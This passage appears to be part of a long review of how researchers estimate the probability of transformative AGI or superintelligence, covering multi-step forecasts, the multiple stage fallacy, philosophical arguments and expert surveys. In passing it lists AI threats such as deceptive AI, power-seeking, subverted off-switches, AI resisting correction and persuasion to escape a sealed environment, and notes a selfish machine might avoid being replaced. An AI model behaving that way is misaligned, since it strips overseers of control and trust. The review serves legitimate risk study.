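### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) divides the creation step into ten smaller ones and puts a probability on each. It answers a question from Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less.

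That is a very high bar. A superhuman AGI that cost too much to run would not meet it, and neither would a cheap one with uneven abilities. In the online discussion of the essay, Ted Sanders wrote that he and Ari Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition, such as an AGI as smart as humans or AI that more than doubles the world's GDP.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | State in October 2026 |
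|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Open; no system can do nearly all human work |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | Open, especially for skills that need practice in the real world |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Not met, though AI does some tasks for far less |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | Not met |
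| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | Investment has soared, but not to the scale required |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No law has stopped development |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | No AI accident has set the field back by years |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | China has not invaded Taiwan, the main case the authors feared |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | None has so far |
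| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | None has so far |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.004, or 0.4%.

The step on learning concerns how long AGI would take to train. A program can play millions of games of Go overnight because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars, despite huge investment, learn more slowly than teenagers because simulations of driving are imperfect and real collisions are expensive. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s, only a few years would remain to train it for every job, and some jobs, such as running a company, seem to take people many years of practice.

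The step on cost has the lowest probability, 16%, and rests on a comparison with the brain. The paper estimates how much computation an artificial system would need to match a brain, and concludes that the combined efficiency of hardware and software would have to improve by about five orders of magnitude. One critic in the discussion replied that machines already match human vision on a range of tasks, although this kind of estimate implies that doing so should take millions of times more computing power than anyone has ever used. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat, and thought that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. That change alone would raise the final answer from 0.4% to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

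No step has clearly succeeded or failed since 2023, so we can't yet conclude much from what has happened. There has been progress on the technical steps, and a lot on some of them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) observe that training compute and algorithmic efficiency have recently grown much faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in chips. They also note that some people already claim to see AGI, but that its transformative economic effects are still to come.

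Three of the twenty years covered by the five steps about derailment have passed without a derailment. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, this raises the steps' joint probability from 38% to about 44%, and the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.46%.

For superintelligence, the definition matters more than the updates. A company could run an ASI in a single data centre at $10,000 an hour, with no robots and no worldwide expansion of chip factories. Without the steps on cost, robots and chip production, the remaining seven multiply to about 9%. That isn't an estimate for ASI either, because algorithms good enough for human work might not be good enough for superintelligence, and removing steps changes the conditions behind the others. But the 0.4% depends heavily on requirements that an ASI could skip, so it is very weak evidence about whether ASI will exist by 2043.

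### One number for creation

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, went to the opposite extreme and gave creation a single probability, p1. It is the chance that transformative AI, which they define as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, emerges within some chosen period. Three conditional probabilities follow: that the AI takes over the main decisions of society (p2), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p3), and that, if its goals are good at first, they go wrong later and the AI resists correction (p4). Catastrophe can come either way, so

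p(doom) = p1 × p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4].

Growiec and Prettner chose values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates of the total risk. They warn that these values are only illustrative and don't represent the views of the people who made the estimates. The last column below divides Growiec and Prettner's total by p1.

| Scenario, as they name it | p1 | p(doom) | Risk if transformative AI arrives |
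|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The radical agnostic and the believer in loving machines report almost the same total risk, although the agnostic thinks transformative AI has an even chance of arriving and the believer is certain it will. If both learned that it would arrive, the agnostic's estimate would double and the believer's would stay the same. So when a public figure puts the risk of doom at 20%, nobody can tell from that how likely they think people are to build the AI.

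Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, no one has yet elicited estimates of p1 to p4 from experts. Some expert judgments do bear on p1, because surveys ask experts when advanced AI will arrive, and Carlsmith's reviewers judged his premises one by one. But no group of experts has estimated all four for the same kind of AI over the same period.

Their paper also treats creation as something a society might choose. They find that a benevolent planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated. But no such planner exists, and they compare the situation to a race in which nobody can credibly promise to stop. They add that even if the United States solved the problem at home, the effort would fail without China and others. So p1 could be high even if nearly everyone wished it were lower.

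### A model with creation hidden inside

A June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%. It uses a bowtie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right meet at the feared event. Six threats lead to that event. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers, such as shutdown mechanisms or international agreements, that might stop it.

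| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive AI | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Locked-in values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

Adding the products gives about 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with each input drawn at random from a range, and some of the ranges extend further up than down.

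This model includes the chance of creating superintelligence in its starting probabilities rather than estimating it as a separate step. The 15% for recursive self-improvement comes from a survey in which the median expert gave AGI roughly a 50% chance by 2060, and from a judgment that this implied about a 15% chance of explosive self-improvement. Many of the other inputs have even weaker support. The 60% failure rate for keeping an AI in a sealed environment draws on games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out.

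The simulation's 90% interval runs only from 11.3% to 14.4%, which is suspiciously narrow for a forecast about AI in 2070. It is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so a high draw for one threat tends to cancel a low draw for another. But all six threats depend on whether advanced AI exists. When the preprint's sensitivity test moved the six starting probabilities up or down together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%.

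Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that his APS systems would exist by 2070. If the same chance applies to such AI, an overall risk of 12.8% means a risk of about 20% if the AI exists and zero if it doesn't. Both figures are far outside the interval. This would have been obvious in a model with a separate node for whether the AI is created.

Models that start after the AI has been created don't address whether humans will build it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, begins its pathways with hazards such as an AI that already has a dangerous capability.

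### The multiple stage fallacy

The ten-step estimate drew the sharpest criticism of any of these models, much of it about multiplying the probabilities. Several readers thought it an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls the multiple stage fallacy. An analyst lists many stages that an outcome requires, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. People can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including ones that later happen.

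The combined probability of a long chain of steps shrinks quickly. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to 2.8%. If all ten are necessary, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, then 2.8% is correct and there is no fallacy. The dispute is over whether those conditions hold.

Suppose the critics of the brain comparison are right, and the chance of running an AGI for less than $25 an hour is 60% instead of 16%. If nothing else changes, the final estimate rises from 0.4% to 1.5%. That would make the essay's title wrong, but the outcome would still look very unlikely because nine other steps remain.

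If running an AGI became that cheap, other things would probably change too. The low cost would likely come from much better algorithms or chips. Better algorithms would probably also learn faster and work with simpler robots. Cheap AGIs would need fewer chips and less electricity for the same amount of work. They might also arrive years earlier, which would leave time to recover from a war or a recession before 2043. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time, using invented numbers.

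| Change to the ten-step chain | Final probability |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.4% |
| Cost step raised from 16% to 60% | 1.5% |
| Also: learning raised to 70%, robots to 80%, chips and electricity to 85% | 6.5% |
| Also: joint chance of avoiding all five derailments raised from 38% to 60% | 10.3% |

None of the new values is extreme, but together they multiply the answer by more than 25. The first change alone multiplies it by less than four, and the rest of the increase comes from adjusting the other steps in light of that change.

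Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They meant each probability to be conditional on success in the earlier steps, and Sanders said his forecast for chip production would have been far lower than 46% without that condition. He also argued that lowering the estimate of computing needs would hardly affect the later steps, because they already assume the cost target has been met.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with something else he wrote. He and Allyn-Feuer gave fairly high odds of derailment, he explained, because transformative AGI, if it came at all, would probably come close to 2043. He agreed that if it were easy and came early, events such as wars would be much less likely to delay it past the deadline. But lower computing needs would make it easy and early. A single probability for the later steps can't describe both meeting the cost target with ten years to spare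 and just meeting it in 2042.

The person making the estimate can also find it hard to imagine the world it assumes. One commenter noted that the estimate started from a 10% chance of a depression over 20 years, which is close to the historical rate. A severe depression might be much less likely in a world where AI already did a fifth of today's work and would soon do nearly all of it. Sanders replied that such AI would not exist for most of the period, so it could not protect the economy or build the factories needed to create it. Both have a point, and the probability would have to change over the 20 years.

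The objection a critic in the discussion pressed hardest was that requiring every influence on progress to be favorable ignores that a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Even perfect conditional probabilities would not fix this. Suppose there are five independent influences, each as likely to be better than average as worse, and AGI arrives in time if their sum is above average. The chance that AGI arrives in time is then 50%, while the chance that all five influences are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

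The critic thought that the ten steps were mostly influences of this kind. Clever algorithms can make up for scarce chips, and a clever enough AI can get by with clumsy robots. A war makes AGI harder but not impossible. On this view, the 70% for war lowers the estimate to account for one possible cause of delay, rather than giving the probability of an event that AGI requires. A fair list would also include things that might speed AGI up. Another commenter gave about a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, a possibility the chain cannot account for.

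Sanders answered that the essay already allowed for trade-offs between algorithms and chips, because it averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. He also said that the war figure was the chance that war doesn't delay AGI past 2043, so it allows for many wars that don't cause such a delay. These replies deal with some of the double counting, but they don't account for the missing accelerations unless the other steps already included them.

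Leaving out alternative routes has a similar effect. If every step in the earlier chain of ten steps at 70% has a backup that works half the time when the main method fails, each step succeeds 85% of the time. The whole chain then has a 20% chance of succeeding instead of 2.8%.

The opposite mistake, making AGI look too likely, is just as easy to make. For AGI not to arrive by 2043, each of 20 years must pass without it. At an annual hazard of 10%, the chance of that is only 12%, and a sceptic could object that this chain also makes its outcome look improbable. Similarly, a fault tree with many routes under an OR gate can make success seem almost certain if the analyst forgets that the routes might all fail for the same reason. The bias comes from which outcome the analyst splits into pieces and from treating the pieces as more independent than they are, not from multiplication itself.

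### The case for breaking the question up

Businesses often make forecasts by multiplying estimates for successive steps. To predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, they estimate what share will open a product page, what share of those will put the product in a basket, and what share of those will pay. One defence of the method, raised in the discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay, is that such estimates, though imperfect, are much better than guessing the final rate directly.

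The comparison helps show when decomposition works. Nobody can pay without first choosing a product, so the steps are necessary, and a business can measure each one on thousands of visitors. There is no such data for the ten steps to AGI, and it is unclear how many of them are necessary.

Sanders made a different defence against the charge of overconfidence, arguing that someone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is likely must be very confident about many things at once. His individual forecasts ranged from 16% to 95%, and he described them as quite uncertain. That uncertainty, compounded over ten steps, produced the 0.4% estimate. To reach 10% over ten steps, the geometric mean of the step probabilities would have to be 79%, and to reach 50% it would have to be 93%.

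This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the list. But a critic who thinks most of the steps can make up for one another only has to be confident about their combined effect, not about each step.

Decomposition also helps forecasters avoid overlooking factors. Someone who gives one overall number may have thought hard about algorithms without considering Taiwan. Sanders said he found it easier to forecast such factors separately than to include them implicitly in a few broad estimates. A list of steps, like GCRI's trees, also shows where people disagree. The critic could dispute the brain comparison because it had its own number.

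Sanders invited the critic to fill in the same ten steps with different probabilities. The critic declined, saying the steps were too poorly defined. For instance, how good "cheap, quality robots" have to be depends on how good the AI is, so two people could give that step 60% and mean different things. A creation tree is useful to people other than its authors only if each node describes an event they could recognise if it happened.

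The two agreed that their disagreement came mainly from different views of how fast AI would speed up its own development. This speedup, which isn't itself one of the ten steps, affects nearly all of them, since AI that did useful research could improve the algorithms, the chips and the robots together. A chain of steps has no place for a shared cause like this, but a network such as the one by Clarke and colleagues can include it as a node with arrows to everything it influences.

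Neither of them could point to much of a track record. The critic said that a good record in practice would outweigh any theoretical objection to the method. Sanders had done well in forecasting competitions, but he credited mostly common sense, time and luck. The questions had also usually concerned the next few months or years, so his success is little evidence that a ten-step chain ending in 2043 is reliable.

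Until somebody tests such chains, a short one is safer because it limits the error that dependence between steps can cause. Carlsmith's creation step has only two parts, so if he was too pessimistic about incentives, correcting the mistake can raise his 52% to 65% at most. But his estimate for the step depends almost entirely on the 65%, and the structure of his model doesn't help us decide whether that number is right.

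## Arguments that superintelligence is possible or impossible

Nobody can measure whether a machine that doesn't exist is feasible, so a figure like Carlsmith's 65% rests partly on argument. Philosophers and computer scientists have reasoned from what brains are, how design works and what computers can calculate, and reached opposite conclusions about whether superintelligence is possible.

Some arguments concern whether human-level AI is possible, and a sound proof that it is impossible would rule out almost every path to superintelligence. Others concern only the step from human level to superintelligence, or only a single method of building AI, and ruling out one method would leave others open.

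### Good's argument

The oldest of these arguments comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than any human could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Each successor could do the same, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

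The argument that a machine better than humans at design can design something better than itself works only if humans designed that machine. In that case, the machine is no better than the best one humans can design, so any machine too good for humans to design is also better than this one. The argument also assumes that a better machine is possible.

Good's argument assumes that the first superintelligent machine exists and describes only what happens next. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading systems do in simulated form. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but his argument supports neither prediction.

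### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing part. "Singularity" in his title means Good's intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues for three premises:

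1. Humans will create AI, within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow, within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow, within decades.

Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", as is the conclusion that there will be AI++. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI mainly on the brain. Every organ seems to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws, and the brain is an organ. Humans are getting steadily better at simulating biological machines. If they simulate a brain closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour, the simulation will behave intelligently.

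There are several well-known objections to this step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that no machine can match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus can both accept that the brain is a mechanism. If it is, humans could in principle build an artificial mechanism of the same kind, even if it wasn't an ordinary computer. These objections therefore apply more to conventional computing than to human-level AI in general.

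John Searle objected that a perfect simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour. His approach seems right for risk analysis, because a machine that produces better science and strategy than any human will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

Dualism is harder to dismiss. If something nonphysical helps control the brain, and humans can't copy it, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong version.

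His other argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weakness is that evolution may have been lucky. We could only be asking this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth doesn't tell us whether evolution usually produces it or did so on one planet in a trillion. But this kind of luck matters less to engineers, who can study a working brain.

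The human brain weighs about a kilogram and a half and runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence in a system of that size and power. Humans may still not be clever enough to build one, and intelligence far above human level may not be possible.

### Beyond the human level

Chalmers's case for AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since improving its accuracy only produces a closer copy of the same brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because programmers nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm.

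An opponent could argue that humans are already at the upper limit of intelligence, or that we can't create anything more intelligent than ourselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached a limit. Even if either were true, a simulated scientist no cleverer than a human but running a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, but he notes that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

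The step to superintelligence in his argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is the most promising part of the argument to attack. The table shows why. It uses his example of a superintelligence 100 times as intelligent as a human and assumes that the first generation is 10% more intelligent than humans.

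| Gain from each generation to the next | After 10 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times human level | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.3 times | More than 10^19 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 1.2 times | Never |

All three patterns begin with a machine that improves on its makers. The thesis has to hold for much longer than anyone has observed, though not forever, since 49 generations are enough in the top row.

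The table also depends on "10% more intelligent" being meaningful. Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, and measuring it on a different scale can turn steady percentage gains into shrinking ones. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version has two premises. The first is that some ability, perhaps programming, amplifies itself, so that better programmers create systems that program better still. The second is that another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises with it. If both premises hold, both abilities will explode, absent defeaters. The second premise could be false. A machine might become a superb programmer but remain poor at politics, and it then wouldn't meet the definition of ASI.

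### Several routes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* strengthens the case that superintelligence is possible by describing more than one way to reach it. ASI-PATH takes routes to a seed AI from the book, which also includes biological enhancement of human cognition and brain-computer interfaces, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). An objection to machine learning or to emulation therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence by itself.

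The biological routes don't require anyone to reproduce a mind in a machine, so genetic selection or drugs might produce cleverer people even if Penrose and the dualists are right. But a cleverer person isn't an artificial superintelligence, and Chalmers expects slow biological tissue and the architecture of the brain to limit how far enhancement can go. Enhanced humans would probably contribute mainly as engineers. They might build an AI where ordinary humans had failed, unless the obstacle was one no engineer could overcome.

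### Unable or unwilling

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people don't want to build such systems or when they stop others from building them.

Chalmers does not count lack of capacity as a defeater. If humans aren't clever enough to build human-level AI, the first premise is false. If they could build it but ban it, all three premises may be true even if ASI is never built. In a commentary for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took "defeaters" to mean anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the argument is only the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.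 Chalmers's narrower definition avoids this problem.

In the earlier creation trees, capacity belongs under "possible" and "the attempt would succeed", while defeaters belong mostly under "someone tries" and "nobody stops it". A lack of resources can count as either a limit on capacity or a defeater. If an ASI would cost ten times the world's annual output, it's hard to say whether humans can't build it or won't pay for it.

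A low probability of ASI makes a ban look unnecessary if ASI is too hard for humans to build, but not if the estimate already assumes a ban. Prinz (2013) observed in a reply to Chalmers that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and Chalmers's argument doesn't establish how likely those are.

Machines could also be unwilling to create greater intelligence. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. A single AI+ that valued creating greater intelligence could do so despite the others' reluctance, but Chalmers notes that this is assured only if it comes first, since existing AI+ systems might otherwise block it.

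Chalmers himself considers motivational defeaters the likeliest reason for superintelligence not to arrive, ahead of any limit on what humans or machines can do.

### Objections to human-level AI

The doubt that Barrett and Baum cite comes from *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (that is, based on faith instead of reason), a 2012 paper by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. They compare the singularity with religious miracles, as momentous, unseen and remote in time, and find no rational argument or empirical evidence good enough to support belief in it. They conclude that the singularity is far from certain, but not that it will never happen. Their doubt covers the whole path to it, including human-level AI.

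"Far from certain" is a modest claim, however, and someone who puts the probability at 70% can agree with it. Chalmers doesn't claim to have a knockdown argument, but he gives reasons for each premise that a critic can weigh one by one, which is hard to do with an article of faith. Anyone who is confident that superintelligence is impossible also needs strong evidence.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) replies more generally to claims of impossibility, arguing that people a generation ago would have called much of today's AI impossible. This is a reason to distrust confident denials, but it isn't evidence that any particular machine is possible, since many things that people once called impossible are still impossible.

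Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Bringsjord and his co-authors. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence. Human intelligence, they say, is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system together with the body and its surroundings. They argue that such systems keep changing and producing new kinds of behaviour, so no mathematical model can capture them well enough, and a computer can only run mathematical models. They think training on data doesn't help, because past behaviour is never a representative sample of what a complex system will do next.

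If they are right, human-level AI on computers is impossible, and so are the routes to ASI that depend on it. But they seem to confuse predicting a system with doing what the system does. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, yet a simulated storm can still behave like a storm. Likewise, an AI doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say, only to say something at least as sensible. Chalmers's argument from emulation requires only that approximate patterns of behaviour be reproduced.

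Humans, too, have only the past to learn from, and they handle new situations well enough to count as intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. Today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject. This may not be mastery, but it is much closer than Landgrebe and Smith's argument would suggest.

### A proof about learning from data

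Most objections of this kind are informal, but one takes the form of a mathematical theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can sample as much data on human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method to find a program that responds to situations as a human might. They argue that this task is intractable even if the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

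A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. For example, a search that doubles with every extra item takes about 10^90 steps for 300 items, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast general method for the engineer's task would also give a fast method for problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no such method. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but claim that nobody can feasibly find the right program by learning it from data.

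In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It treats the pairs of situations and responses as if they could follow almost any pattern, but human behaviour follows particular patterns, which may be much easier to learn. A problem can be intractable in its hardest cases and still be solvable in others. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is intractable in general, for example, yet programs have found the exact shortest route for some lists of tens of thousands of cities.

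Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in tendency of real learning systems to favour some patterns over others, because a method that fails on arbitrary data can succeed on data that suits its tendencies.

Even a repaired proof would apply to only one method and one goal. It would not rule out brain emulation, for instance, which copies an existing program instead of searching for one. A superintelligence also does not have to be human-like. A system that learned by checking its own proofs or running its own experiments could surpass human scientists without imitating their behavior.

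### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating self-improvement would follow and end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually slows down. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is a little over 8 billion this year.

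Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

A single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the job gets only ten times faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the sceptics' view that the slow part of AI research may be experiments, which need a lot of computing power. Hardware also has physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

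His last general reason for doubt is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in players' ratings.

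The example from games is weaker than it looks. On the usual rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether performance has lagged behind computing therefore depends on whether skill is measured by rating or by odds. But people who predict an intelligence explosion face the same difficulty, since they need a scale on which the growth is both real and important.

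Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

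In Bostrom's argument, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. Growth becomes explosive if recalcitrance falls as the AI becomes more intelligent. Bostrom imagines that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, about in line with Moore's law and progress in software, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. But Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that chipmakers kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

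These criticisms seriously weaken the two arguments, which offer very little evidence for a long explosion, but they weaken the idea of an explosion less. One reply uses economic models in which AI workers can multiply, so that a growing number of researchers makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* reports that two proponents, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, consider explosive growth "hard to avoid" even on conservative assumptions. It objects that their result needs "mammoth assumptions", including that knowledge spillovers can fully offset diminishing returns.

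Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, supports part of Thorstad's case. He shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero, which makes this kind of explosion harder to achieve than recent models suggest. But he also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a fixed date. And a model that predicts infinity can still be accurate for a while, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of something that later levels off. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement large enough to matter for safety is credible.

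For the creation step, it matters more that Thorstad is arguing against a rapid intelligence explosion rather than against superintelligence in general. To show how demanding the explosion hypothesis is, he calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Neither rate is fast enough to count as an explosion for most of the authors he criticises, but both lead to superintelligence, and the faster one could do so well before 2100. Humans might also build it by ordinary engineering, without self-improving AI. Thorstad's doubts therefore lower the chance of a sudden takeoff much more than the chance that humans ever build an ASI.

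*Humanity in the Age of AI* adds that no AI system has ever improved itself in a sustained and open-ended way without human direction. This is some evidence against an intelligence explosion starting from a seed AI below human level, but little evidence against Good's argument, in which the explosion begins only when a machine surpasses its human designers.

### From argument to probability

None of the impossibility arguments seems strong enough to justify a low value for "possible". Brains show that human-level intelligence can exist, but superintelligence has no such precedent. The case for it depends on the less well supported assumption that evolution stopped well short of the limit of intelligence. A reasonable person could still choose 80%, as in the invented example at the start, or 95%. In that example, choosing 95% instead of 80% raises the chance that humans build an ASI only from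 30% to 36%, because three other conditions must also be met.

These arguments are even less useful for predicting dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. According to Chalmers, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, a forecast he later abandoned. Chalmers's premise allowed centuries for human-level AI, but in 2010 he guessed that it had a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. All four took Good's idea seriously, but their dates differed because they made different guesses about hardware, software and the brain, which the idea leaves open.

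Whether people will choose to build superintelligence depends on what they want and what they fear from one another. Chalmers discussed the risks with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, and asked whether the government might try to prevent human-level AI. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

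## Surveys and forecasts by experts

Researchers have polled computer scientists about when AI will reach human level since at least 1972, but they have rarely asked whether it will surpass that level. Anyone who wants a probability of superintelligence from these polls usually has to derive it from answers about AGI.

### Early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives his results as 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for longer. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, about 60% of those counted expected human-level machines within 50 years, or by 2022.

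At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field of AI, 123 people voted on when machines would first be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of these, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years.

Three years later Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got very different answers at a conference about building AGI. Baum and Ben Goertzel later worked on GCRI's calculation. In their study, published in 2011, respondents saw a 50% chance that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass as human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. But only 21 people answered, on paper and not anonymously, and all of them had chosen to attend the conference.

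Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Müller and Bostrom mention the same tendency to answer "in 25 years or so", regardless of when the question is asked. If the predicted date stays about 20 years away for decades, forecasters can't be learning much from developments during that time.

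### Asking about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey is one of the few with a question about superintelligence. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They first asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), able to match a typical human in most professions, would exist if science continued "without major negative disruption". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

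Respondents then had to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

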